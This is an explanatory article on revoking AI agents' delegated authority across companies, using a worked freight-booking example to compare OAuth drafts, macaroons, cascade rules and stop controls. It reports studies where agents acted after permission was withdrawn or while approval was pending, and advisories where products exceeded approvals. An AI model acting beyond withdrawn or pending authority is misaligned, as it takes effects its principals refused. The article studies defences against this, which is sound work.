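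A simulation with 1,000 gateways compared ten simplified designs while an operator blocked delivery to some gateways. With 20% blocked, a design modeled on Shared Signals reached only the other 80%. Two kinds of design reached every gateway within the study's limits on overhead. One combined pushed signals, repair messages between neighboring gateways, and a log that any gateway could read. It let through about 0.9 unauthorized calls per gateway. The other had gateways regularly check a signed log. It let through about 51 calls per gateway but needed a quarter fewer messages. With 50% blocked, the repair design still let through fewer than two calls per gateway but exceeded the limit on messages. The simulation modeled designs rather than testing products, but its results suggest that reliable delivery needs a second route that doesn't depend on the first.

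### The confirmation Nadia needs

When Alder's screen shows "delivered", Nadia knows only that Birch has reached C2. To know that the stop worked, she needs evidence of C4 and C5 from each company.

| Company | Evidence of refusal (C4) | Evidence about effects (C5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | The ordering system refuses the purchasing agent's token | The order book shows no further orders |
| Birch | The sourcing agent and the authorization server refuse the Birch token | Stock and delegation records show no new reservation or freight request |
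| Cedar | The freight agent refuses the token that Birch's agent holds | Cedar's records show no new work on the order |
| The carrier | The booking interface refuses the token that Cedar's agent holds | The booking records show no truck |

Each receipt has to identify the service, the revoked authority, the event and the time refusal began. Otherwise, Birch could send a truthful receipt for a different revocation. Evidence about effects should come from a source other than the service that refuses the calls, as the file and row counts did in the experiment. At the carrier, this means checking the bookings themselves.

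Collecting these receipts needn't take long. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that combines them, and with 1,024 gateways it took about four seconds to store the receipts and a few thousandths of a second to reach a verdict. The program reports a revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated, and a late receipt can't erase a violation. Nadia would know to phone the carrier at once if she saw "partly enforced" at 10:12, and she would know she had a truck to cancel if she saw "violated" at 10:14.

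A verdict of "complete" takes longer because it has to wait until the observation period ends. If that period lasts until the carrier's token expires, Nadia can't get the verdict before 11:08. Even then, it is weaker than a certificate that the retired authority can cause no further effect, because it covers only the services and calls that someone listed in advance. Nadia can't write that list herself because she doesn't know whom Birch's agent contacted. If the agent also asked a second freight company for space, and Birch leaves that company off the list, all four companies can send accurate confirmations while another truck heads for the warehouse.

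## Can revocation be made to follow the delegation chain?

A revocation signal has to reach every company that holds authority from Nadia, and she can't list them. When Cedar's agent presents its token at 10:13, the carrier could instead trace the token back to Nadia's grant, find that she withdrew it at 10:11, and refuse the booking. Nobody at Alder would need to know that the carrier was involved.

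### What the carrier needs to know

The truck booking depends on four permissions: Nadia's grant at Alder, and those that Birch, Cedar and the carrier recorded when they issued their own tokens. The carrier can look up its own. For each of the other three, it needs an identifier that the issuing company recognizes, an address where it can ask about that identifier, and permission to ask. It also needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes.

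The act claim, which lists the agents that took part, provides none of this. It might show the carrier that Alder's purchasing agent was involved, but that agent may be working for thirty buyers, and the carrier can't tell whose grant led to this truck. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, lists the lack of a synchronous revocation cascade as one of the gaps in current standards. A cascade revokes a permission and everything derived from it.

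Several other drafts are relevant to this gap. Those discussed below are individual submissions, which anyone can make, and no IETF working group had adopted any of them in the versions described here.

### A signed record of each delegation

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes a new claim that records how authority moved from agent to agent. At each step, the authorization server adds a signed record with the two agents' identifiers, the time and, optionally, the scope or a detailed policy. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign the record too, so that the server can't invent a delegation and the agent can't later deny one. The carrier's token would contain two records, one for Alder's agent delegating to Birch's and one for Birch's delegating to Cedar's. The records could also include a reference to Nadia's original approval.

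Under this proposal, if Nadia withdraws her approval, every token derived from it must count as invalid at every company. If Alder's agent withdraws only its delegation to Birch's agent, the tokens of Birch's agent and every agent further down the chain become invalid, and Alder's agent can continue. Revoking one agent's token affects only that token, so Nadia would again have to choose the right control.

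The rules for detecting a revocation are weaker than the rules about its effect. In one place, Liu, Zhu and colleagues require services to verify that the original authorization is still valid, but elsewhere they only recommend this and let a service rely on the signature that an authorization server made when it issued the token. That signature shows that Nadia's permission was valid at 10:08, but doesn't show whether it was still valid at 10:13. Companies must also use at least one of three methods to detect revocations: tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes, introspection of the tokens in the chain, or notifications from upstream servers. A carrier that chose 15-minute tokens would comply with that rule and still accept the booking.

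The carrier has nothing to send to Alder's server for introspection, because it never receives Nadia's original token and the chain records contain neither the token nor its serial number. It could send the reference to her approval instead if Alder offered a way to look it up, but the draft leaves that to each deployment. The carrier also may not know which company's server to query. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which each company's server re-signs the earlier records with its own key, so every signature on the carrier's token would be the carrier's own. They concede that checking every step may be impractical between companies or at high volume.

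Each record also adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to a token, so five can add as much as 5 KB, and many web servers limit a request's headers to about 8 KB in total. The draft recommends a maximum of five delegations. A server can instead store the chain and put only a link in the token, but then the carrier has to make another request to read it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also recommend that the authorization server ask the user before authority passes to a new agent or another company, unless an existing agreement covers it. This might have helped Nadia before anything went wrong, because she would have seen Cedar's name if Birch's server had a way to reach her.

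### Identifying the actors and the workflow

McGuinness's Actor Profile makes the act claim more precise by requiring each actor's entry to state the context in which its name has meaning, so that the carrier can distinguish Cedar's "freight-agent" from another company's. The profile forbids services to read this context as the issuer of the token or as evidence of a particular step, even though it looks like an address where the carrier could check the actor's status.

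McGuinness accepts that revoking a delegation doesn't affect tokens that downstream agents already hold. A server that knows the delegation has ended should refuse to issue new ones, however long the chain is. For long chains in which people may withdraw consent at any time, he recommends short-lived tokens and introspection at sensitive services. At the carrier, however, introspection wouldn't reveal Nadia's revocation.

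*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an identifier that might serve better, although the draft has no section on revocation. The authorization server generates a random identifier when a workflow starts, and every later token in that workflow must carry it unchanged, even after crossing into another company. Alder and the carrier would share an identifier for the coat order and nothing else, and the boot order would have a different identifier.

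Alder could publish a list of workflows it has stopped, and the carrier could check the list before accepting a booking. The companies would need to agree on where the list is and who may add to it. Every company in a workflow sees its identifier, so the carrier would also need proof that Alder started the workflow. Otherwise, Birch could stop Alder's order by reporting the identifier. Because the identifier covers the whole workflow, Alder couldn't use it to stop only Cedar and let Birch keep setting aside coats.

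Prasad and colleagues define six versions of their scheme. In three, companies trust the authorization server's account of the chain, and in the other three each agent also signs proof of its part. Either way, the token can reveal the full list of actors, a selection, or only the latest one. Access decisions take into account any earlier actors the token reveals, unlike in the basic token exchange standard, so the carrier could refuse a booking because Alder's agent was on the list.

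### What changed in DAAP

*Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, March 2026) set the strictest cascade rule. Every delegated token carried the identifier of its parent grant, and revoking a grant had to revoke all its descendants at once, preferably in a single database transaction so that none stayed valid even briefly. An optional extension streamed events to other systems in real time.

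The rule covered only delegations between agents from the same developer, because the server had to reject any delegation to another developer's agent. Alder's agent therefore couldn't have delegated to Birch's. The cascade could be immediate because one server held every record, which isn't the case when four companies keep separate records.

In August, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) replaced that version with a much smaller one that no longer covers event delivery. The new draft recommends, but no longer requires, that deployments be able to revoke every token derived from an original authorization, and it leaves the method to each implementation. For delegation between companies, Kumar refers readers to the crossing procedure by Schwenkschuster and colleagues. He also reports that Grantex, the software built around the proposal, doesn't yet conform to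 the new version. Nadia loses little from the change because the March rule would never have reached Birch.

| Draft | Version | What the token records | Effect of an upstream revocation on other companies' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | June 2026 | A signed record of each delegation | They become invalid, but a company may use short lifetimes instead of checking |
| McGuinness | April 2026 | Each actor, with the context for its name | They work until they expire |
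| Prasad and colleagues | June 2026 | One identifier for the workflow, and some or all of the actors | No section on revocation |
| Kumar | March 2026 | The grant and its parent | None, because delegation stays with one developer |
| Kumar | August 2026 | The standard act claim | A recommendation to support revoking all derived tokens |

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

In all these drafts, an authorization server takes part in every delegation. Other designs let an agent make a more restricted copy of its own token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. The best known is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014.

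Suppose that Alder has an account with the carrier, and the carrier issues Alder's agent a macaroon for booking freight. The carrier gives it an identifier, A-58, and signs the identifier with a secret key K that it keeps to itself:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "A-58")

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Before passing the token to Birch's agent, Alder's agent adds a restriction, using s₀ as the key:

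s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "coat order only")

It gives Birch's agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. Birch's agent adds a restriction of its own and passes the result to Cedar's agent:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "one truck, before 11:00")

When Cedar's agent presents the token, the carrier starts from K, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the booking satisfies both restrictions. Cedar's agent can add restrictions but can't remove any. To drop "one truck, before 11:00", for instance, it would need s₁, which it never received.

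Biscuits, a later design, work similarly but use public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check them. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an OAuth counterpart that ties each token to its holder's key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key.

Narrowing a token this way is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the issuer doesn't learn what it has authorized. Birch's agent could make ten restricted copies for ten freight companies, and the carrier's records would still show only the token it gave Alder. The carrier therefore can't stop the work by listing the tokens derived from it and revoking each one.

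Revocation doesn't have to follow the delegation chain, because every copy carries the identifier A-58. If Nadia tells the carrier at 10:11 to revoke A-58, and the booking interface looks up that identifier on every request, it will refuse Cedar's agent at 10:13. It will also refuse the other nine freight companies, which neither Nadia nor the carrier knew about. This requires a lookup on every request, which the design was partly meant to avoid, but the carrier can do it in its own database, which is much easier than asking three other companies.

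Revoking A-58 stops everything derived from it, including the truck for the boots if Alder used one macaroon for all its freight. Alder can avoid this by asking the carrier for a separate token for each order. Biscuits also give each added set of restrictions its own identifier, so a service can revoke one branch. But someone has to tell the carrier which identifier to revoke, and Alder's agent never saw the restrictions that Birch's agent added for Cedar.

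Macaroons could also give Alder control. Alder's agent could restrict the token so that it works only with a recent confirmation from Alder's server that the order stands. Cedar's agent would have to fetch the confirmation before booking, and the carrier could verify it without contacting Alder. Alder would stop issuing confirmations at 10:11, but a five-minute confirmation issued at 10:10 would still work at 10:13. Cedar's agent also couldn't book anything for this order while Alder's server was down.

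### An agent with more than one customer

Cedar's agent also moves chairs for Elm, a furniture maker. If revoking Alder's authority disables Cedar's agent, Elm's deliveries stop as well.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), a proposal from China Mobile, carries this risk. It defines a request that revokes an agent by its identifier, along with its sub-agents down to a chosen depth or without limit. The reply lists every agent affected, whereas the 2013 standard returns only a 200 status code. The request can also suspend an agent for a set number of seconds, which might be all Nadia needs while she corrects the quantity. But the request applies to the agent and, by default, all its tokens, so a cascade from Alder that reached Cedar's agent would stop the chairs too. Chen and Su don't explain how a server would find sub-agents at other companies, and their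 security section still reads "TBD".

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single link between two agents instead. They treat delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to the agents it has authorized. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid links connects it to a trusted starting point. When someone withdraws a link e from the graph G, the agents that should lose authority are

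T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one valid path reaches, and "\" means "without". The formula gives the agents that lose all their authority when the link is withdrawn.

In the coat order, one path reaches Cedar's agent from Alder through Birch, and another reaches it directly from Elm. If Birch withdraws its link to Cedar, the path from Elm remains, so T is empty and Cedar's agent keeps working. Without the path from Elm, T would contain Cedar's agent and any agent that depended only on it.

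Whether this is right depends on what the links authorize. Suppose Cedar's agent plans to put Alder's coats and Elm's chairs on the same truck. Elm still wants the truck, so the booking should stand. But if the truck is only for coats, Elm's permission is no reason to send it. A carrier that checked only whether someone had authorized Cedar's agent to book trucks would find Elm's permission and send the truck despite Nadia's revocation.

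Liu, Yu and Jiang partly address this by recording a permission with each delegation that specifies the customer, resource and action. If the companies keep a separate graph for each customer's permission, Elm's link doesn't appear in Alder's graph, so Cedar's agent loses its permission for the coats but keeps its permission for the chairs. An ordinary cascade limited to the coat order would do the same. VERA's rule improves on that cascade only when two sources of authority support the same permission, as with the shared truck.

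It also exposes a mistake that software could easily make with several revocations at once. Suppose that Alder's agent splits the coat order between Birch and a second wholesaler, and both engage Cedar's agent. Withdrawing either wholesaler's link alone leaves the other path intact, so Cedar's agent keeps its authority. If both links are withdrawn but the software calculates the effect of each separately and combines the results, Cedar's agent still keeps its authority, although no path remains. Liu, Yu and Jiang found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches of revocations they tried on randomly generated graphs. Software has to remove all the links first and then calculate which agents are still connected.

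### How well single-link revocation performed

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on workflows built in LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent, and in eight the sharing spanned more than one operator.

They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single link under different rules. Cutting off an agent and everything below it gave the intended result in only 35.7% of cases. In the 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, this cascade disabled the agent every time, while VERA always preserved it. A cascade confined to one operator's own systems gave the intended result in 49.0% of cases. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed to another operator, as it should when Nadia revokes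 a token at Alder.

VERA was right in all 1,960 cases, but only because the researchers used its rule to define the right answer. The other percentages depend on workflows they designed. There is less evidence from real software. The researchers found 47 workflow graphs in the code of 28 published LangGraph applications, and 31 of these graphs contained an agent that received work from more than one source. Sharing agents therefore seems common within applications, but this is weak evidence of how often companies share them.

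VERA also lets a company check the result without asking a central service. The company receives a bundle of signed evidence with three parts:

- For each agent that keeps its authority, the bundle shows one unbroken path.
- For each agent that loses it, the bundle lists every link that agent had accepted, so nobody can hide one that still works.
- A roster of all the agents that had authority ensures that nobody can leave an agent out.

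In the LangGraph tests, the checking software rejected all 500 revocations signed by the wrong party and all 260 bundles with a missing link. A check took about 46 milliseconds for a network of 200 agents, and a company needs to run one only when a revocation arrives.

These guarantees depend on assumptions that don't hold for the coat order. Each company must already have the others' public keys, but Alder and the carrier have never dealt with each other. A federation must sign the roster, but none exists for a retailer, a wholesaler, a freight company and a carrier that happened to work together on Tuesday morning. VERA doesn't handle an operator that signs false statements. Liu, Yu and Jiang also leave delivery out of scope, so VERA can determine that Cedar's agent should stop, but someone still has to get the revocation to the carrier by 10:13.

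### What companies would have to reveal

Birch earns its money as an intermediary between Alder, the retailer, and Cedar, the carrier. If every token contains the full chain, Cedar learns that the order comes from Alder and could offer to work with it directly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain exposes business relationships that may be sensitive among competitors, and suggest pseudonyms for the agents. But if only Birch knows who a pseudonym stands for, Cedar can't use it to ask Alder anything.

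McGuinness allows an authorization server to hide earlier actors when a service looks up a token, as long as it marks the chain as incomplete. A service that bases any security decision on those actors must then refuse the request. So if Birch hid the earlier actors and the carrier relied on the chain to check for revocations, Cedar would lose the booking.

VERA has a similar problem with customers outside the chain. To prove that Cedar's agent still has authority after Birch withdraws its link, the evidence has to include the path from Elm. Anyone who checks the evidence therefore learns that Elm ships with Cedar. In tests, the evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so it still disclosed most of the network.

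A shared workflow identifier reveals much less. In the most private version of Prasad and colleagues' scheme, the carrier would see only Cedar's agent and a random number. Two companies could still discover they were working on the same order by comparing their numbers.

The companies could also pass the question up the chain one step at a time. The carrier would ask Cedar whether the order was still valid, Cedar would ask Birch, and Birch would ask Alder. Each would deal only with a company it already knew, and only the answer would come back. All three would have to reply before the carrier could confirm the truck.

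### Companies that don't answer or don't take part

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each run a status service that works 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about 9 hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three work about 99.7% of the time, and the carrier couldn't complete its check for about 26 hours a year. If it refused bookings during those hours, it would lose business because of a fault at a retailer it had never heard of. If it accepted them, Nadia's revocation would fail whenever Alder's server was down. Saving earlier answers would let bookings continue, but the carrier might then act on an answer from before 10:11. If the carrier instead looks up a root identifier in its own database, the check doesn't depend on other companies once the revocation has reached the carrier.

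A company that ignores the scheme does more damage than one that is briefly offline. The other companies' records don't help if the carrier doesn't check the chain, and the carrier has nothing to trace if Birch doesn't record it. Signatures prevent an agent from deleting records, but Birch's server can still start a new chain. Under the proposal by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, a token without a chain represents an original authorization, so Cedar would treat Birch as the source of the order.

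Birch could do this in good faith, since wholesalers often buy freight in their own name. McGuinness lets a service announce that delegated requests must identify their actors, but an order Birch places for itself isn't a delegated request. Cedar can't tell from the token whether Birch is acting for Alder or on its own behalf.

The macaroon design requires the least from the companies in the middle. Birch and Cedar only need to pass the token along, while the carrier has to check A-58 and Alder needs an account with the carrier. But Cedar's agent might not use the token, because Cedar may get a better rate on its own account, which Nadia can't revoke.

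## What can still happen after the authority is gone?

If Cedar's agent books the truck on Cedar's own account with the carrier, Nadia's revocation can't stop the booking, even if every server in the chain processes the revocation correctly. The agent books the truck because of her order, but its authority to do so comes from Cedar's contract with the carrier.

### Why Cedar would use its own account

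Besides a better rate, Cedar's account probably comes with a monthly invoice, and the carrier knows whom to bill if a load doesn't turn up. The carrier has no contract with Alder, so a booking based on Nadia's permission is worth less to the carrier. A system that uses the account is also much simpler to build, because Birch only has to send Cedar a request and nobody has to decide whether permission to place orders covers booking a truck.

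Cedar also has a security reason to keep credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* surveys designs that keep a service's credentials with an intermediary, so that the agent never handles them. In one, called SUDP, a custodian program holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a standardized description of the operation, and then carries out the matching operation itself. If an attacker tricks the agent with a malicious document, the agent has no credentials to reveal.

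Cedar could use such a custodian to restore the connection to Nadia. The custodian would hold the login for the carrier account and ask Birch before each booking whether the order still stood. That would work only if Birch had already heard from Alder or checked with Alder before answering. Cedar would also have to build the check for its customers' benefit. OAuth doesn't require it to, because Cedar is entitled to use its own account. Without the check, Alder has to cancel its order with Birch as any customer would, and hope that Birch cancels with Cedar before the truck leaves.

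### Work that no longer needs a token

Even if every token depended on Nadia's grant, some of the work could continue after the tokens stopped working. A service normally checks a token when it accepts a request. If it stores the request to carry out later, the program that does so may run under the company's own permissions and never check the token.

Suppose the agents have got this far when the last token in the chain becomes invalid.

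| In-flight work | Example in the coat order | What happens without further action |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | A packing request is waiting in the queue of Birch's warehouse | A warehouse program reads it and has the coats packed |
| Reservation | Birch's stock system is holding 4,000 coats for Alder | Other retailers can't buy them until the hold ends |
| Scheduled job | Cedar's system will send the driver instructions at 16:00 | The scheduler sends them |
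| Copied data | Cedar has a list of Alder's store addresses | Cedar keeps the list |
| Committed action | The carrier has confirmed a truck | The truck arrives |

Birch could stop the packing by checking the order again when the request leaves the queue, and Cedar could do the same when its scheduler starts the job. Someone must release the hold on the coats. No check can recall the store addresses, so Alder has to rely on its contracts to get the copy deleted. Someone must cancel the truck separately, which may cost money.

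### What canceling a task promises

Cancellation seems better suited to such work than revocation because it applies to the job itself, but the two main agent protocols guarantee little. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a way to contain faults among cooperating agents, compares the stop controls in several agent systems. Version 1.0 of A2A has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one. The receiving agent attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". The protocol also gives the operator no way to block an action just before it takes effect or to reverse it afterward.

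The Model Context Protocol has a similar operation for long-running tasks. According to Zhu and Wang in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, its specification treats cancellation as "eventually consistent", which means that a task's recorded state may not match the actual work for a while. A client could see a task marked as canceled while its tool was still running.

These weak promises are reasonable, because the protocols can't guarantee more than the receiving company can deliver. Zhu and Wang point out that the effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. Birch can often just discard a task that its agent hasn't accepted yet. Once the agent accepts the task, messages may be waiting in a queue. Once it starts work, it may have passed permission to other agents, and near the end the booking may go through before the cancellation takes effect.

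Apart from stopping everything, the controls that *Airlock* compares act on a single call, message, task, run or handoff, and none of them finds the later steps that used a bad result. By 10:11 the figure of 4,000 may be in the packing request, the stock hold and the freight request, and canceling the task that introduced it doesn't show where it was copied.

### Stop controls inside one company

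Stopping an agent reliably is hard even when one company controls all the software. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools, describes a stop as a race against running tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents. One stop test of the study's own harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause was never found.

Khan (2026) provides more systematic evidence in *Stop Means Stop*, which tested the stop controls of six open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph (Python), LangGraph (JavaScript), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The main tests used no language model. Khan built small workflows from ordinary functions, in which each action added a line to a log, and decided beforehand what would count as a failure. The log showed whether an action had taken effect after the framework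 reported a stop.

In all six frameworks, a tool could still take effect after the caller saw the run canceled. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool was running on a separate thread, a common way to run slow operations. Cancellation ended the caller's wait but left the tool running. Three of the Python frameworks stopped cleanly when the same tool ran in a form that Python can interrupt. An operator who clicks "cancel" is unlikely to know which form a tool uses.

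Approval controls also failed in the five frameworks that can pause for a person's decision before a sensitive action. During the pause, another action in the same step could go ahead, so the person might reject something that had already happened. CrewAI requests feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times on three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger this failure. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the approval request was pending. The rate ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use. On a benchmark that Khan didn't write, the models mostly carried out sensitive actions one at a time.

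The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every action before a tool performs it. It holds an action until a person decides, permanently blocks any action the person rejects, lets each action through only once, and blocks anything from a canceled run, however late it arrives. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause, and the check added about a millisecond to each write. If SoundGate is down, tools must not act.

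SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. A developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a way around it, although Khan shows that the operating system can block a tool's network traffic to anywhere except the gate. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already let through, such as a payment request awaiting a reply. Each test took place within a single framework. In the coat order, Alder's gate would stop Alder's tools, but the relevant gate would be at Cedar or the carrier, and someone would still have to send it Nadia's cancellation.

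### When every stop succeeds and the work continues

Zhu and Wang built their study around a case in which nothing malfunctions. A remote agent works for two customers. The first customer's task leaves a message in a durable queue, which keeps messages through a restart, and a reservation with an outside provider. The customer then cancels the task and gets a successful response, revokes the token that started the work, and sees its own process exit. All three reports are accurate, but the remote agent then reads the message and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

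In the coat order, the remote agent would be Cedar's. The queued message would tell it to confirm a truck that the carrier was holding, and it would do so even though Nadia's screen showed that the stops had succeeded. Those reports would be accurate, but none of them would cover the queue. Shutting down Cedar's agent would solve Nadia's problem, but it would also stop the agent's work for Elm, its other customer.

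Zhu and Wang propose a four-part remedy that treats Nadia's original permission as a "root". First, Alder retires the root in a permanent record. The record has a version number, so Nadia can immediately issue a new permission for 400 coats without reactivating the old one. Once the root is retired, no server may issue or extend authority under the old version. Alder also freezes a list of the services that might act under that version and a list of the messages that companies have already sent one another under it.

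Second, every service where an action could take effect installs a "fence", a check that blocks any action that relies on the retired permission. The carrier installs its fence some time after Alder retires the root, and it may accept a booking in between. Zhu and Wang let such a booking stand, but the carrier has to issue a receipt for it afterward. The carrier uses the order of events in its own log to decide whether the booking or the fence came first, so the companies don't have to compare clocks.

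Third, each company accounts for the work it already has. It may have ended the work, completed it before the fence, or moved it to another valid permission. If Elm's permission alone is enough to book a shared truck, the carrier can switch the booking to that permission in a single step. It can't switch if the booking needed both customers' permission, or if switching would enlarge the booking.

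Last, the companies account for messages between them. Suppose Birch reports an empty outgoing queue a moment before its agent sends Cedar a freight request, and Cedar reports an empty incoming queue a moment before the request arrives. Both reports are correct, but work is still on its way. Zhu and Wang therefore require every message to have a unique identifier and demand that

π(S) = T = π(E)

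T is the list that Alder froze, S is the set of sending records, and E is the set of ending records, which show whether each message was accepted, refused at a fence or expired. The function π reduces each record to its message identifier. The equation holds only if every message on the list has exactly one sending record and one ending record. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one missing message and one duplicate would cancel out.

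### Three verdicts

A separate program checks the evidence and returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every listed service has its fence in place and the companies have accounted for all earlier work and messages. "Not quiescent" means the evidence shows something still live, such as an open task or a booking accepted after the fence. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. If Cedar doesn't reply while the carrier reports an open reservation, the verdict is "not quiescent", because a known problem takes precedence over missing evidence. Neither of the other verdicts becomes "quiescent" just because time passes.

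A verdict of "quiescent" means that Nadia's retired permission can't support any new action at the listed services. The agents may still be active and earlier bookings may still stand, so a truck could already be on its way. If Cedar books through its own account, the booking depends on Cedar's contract, and retiring Nadia's permission doesn't affect it. Nadia could receive an accurate certificate at the same time as the carrier's confirmation.

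Some companies can't be certified. Cedar's replies could be the same whether or not a booking is waiting in one of its queues. Zhu and Wang conclude that if a company offers no reliable way to query its work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt, the correct verdict remains "indeterminate". Most of today's suppliers probably fall into this group, since A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque and doesn't require it to supply such evidence.

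### What the 17 tests showed

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In the most relevant cases, a worker process reported that it had scheduled an action. The controlling program then either intervened or did nothing before sending a cancellation. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and submitted the action anyway.

| Intervention before the cancellation | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
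| None | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retire the root only | 1 | Accepted |
| Retire the root and install a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, then restart the system | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process still holding outdated records | 1 | Refused |

The run that only retired the root is the most informative for Nadia because it resembles what she did at 10:11. Retiring the root prevented new permissions, but the action already scheduled still went through. The worker behaved the same way in every run, so the fence caused the difference in outcomes.

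In the other cases, the system correctly withheld its certificate when a service was opaque, a fence was missing, or a task or message was still open. A separately written program matched all 17 outcomes and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

The test suite is small, and Zhu and Wang wrote the system, the cases and both programs. Everything ran locally without outside services, using harmless records in place of real transactions. They didn't test a version that only revoked a token or one that only ended a process, so those parts of their argument rest on reasoning. The results show that the design works as intended when every participant follows it. The tests couldn't show whether four companies would agree on a list of services, keep matching message records and sign receipts for one another.

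### Checking authority at the moment of effect

The fence succeeds because it checks permission at the last point where the service can still refuse. What that check has to establish is the subject of Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. A live permission isn't enough. The facts it was based on must still hold, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, it must cover this exact action, and nobody may have canceled the branch of work that the action belongs to. If C is the set of justifications offered for an action and x is the action together with the current state of the world, the rule is

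Authorized(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

In words, at least one justification J must meet all the conditions by itself. Otherwise a service could combine parts of different approvals into one that nobody gave. Suppose a manager at Alder approves a truck at $900. The price rises to $1,200, and she approves the new price but then withdraws that approval. She never withdraws the $900 approval. A service that checks each condition separately would find one approval that is still live and another that matches the current price, and would let the booking through, although no live approval covers $1,200.

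The check and the booking also have to be a single operation. If the carrier's software checks at 10:13:00 and books at 10:13:02, a revocation that arrives in between doesn't stop the booking. A database can prevent this by locking the relevant records until both steps are done.

Real products have had flaws of this kind. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the coding and assistant products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after a user had approved running it. The frameworks LangChain and OpenHands also carry out approved calls without checking the approval again.

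Agents don't make up for a service's failure to check whether authority still holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on local services, with a system prompt that allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how many runs, out of 36 unless stated otherwise, ended in an unauthorized action when the service didn't check.

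| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Anthropic's interface refused the remaining Fable runs under a cybersecurity rule, so Fable's totals are smaller. The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases without a signal, nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, their tools could reveal it, but most of the models still usually went ahead.

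The second column is more encouraging for Nadia because a plain notice that approval was gone almost eliminated the problem in the three strongest models. It would be worth having Birch's and Cedar's software pass such a notice to their agents, in addition to revoking tokens. A notice can still arrive too late, as in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, where it sent the preparation and the final action together before any notice could reach it. When the service itself checked permission at the moment an action would take effect, it refused every unauthorized action, as its design guarantees.

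An agent can still make use of its work after a refusal. In a separate test, agents fixed software bugs and published the result. Without telling them, Santos-Grueiro revoked their permission to publish to the live version. The three strongest models still published there in all 12 runs without a permission check. With a check in place, they published nothing to the live version, and in 11 of 12 runs they moved on to a test version for which they had separate permission. This shows that agents can follow a planned fallback, but it is little evidence of how they would improvise one, because the instructions had named the test version as an alternative.

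### What an effect check costs

The check adds little computing time. Santos-Grueiro found that it took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler authorization check, and added less than a millisecond on average to a complete request that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures come from a desktop computer and rented cloud machines under one researcher's control. They don't include the delay of asking an unrelated company, or the bookings lost when that company doesn't answer.

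Between companies, the check also can't be both local and completely up to date. The carrier can lock its own records while it makes a booking, but it can't lock Alder's. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approving company to issue a reservation of authority, a signed permission for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The carrier uses it up in the same operation that books the truck. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and every company's clock is within ε of the true time, the carrier can use it no later than

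τ + 2ε

after Alder issues it. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 32 seconds. If Alder issued one at 10:10:50, Cedar's agent could use it until about 10:11:22 despite Nadia's revocation at 10:11, but not at 10:13. Shortening the reservation reduces this window but makes it more likely that a legitimate booking will miss it. To remove the window altogether, Alder would have to be able to revoke reservations at the carrier, or the two companies would have to complete each booking together.

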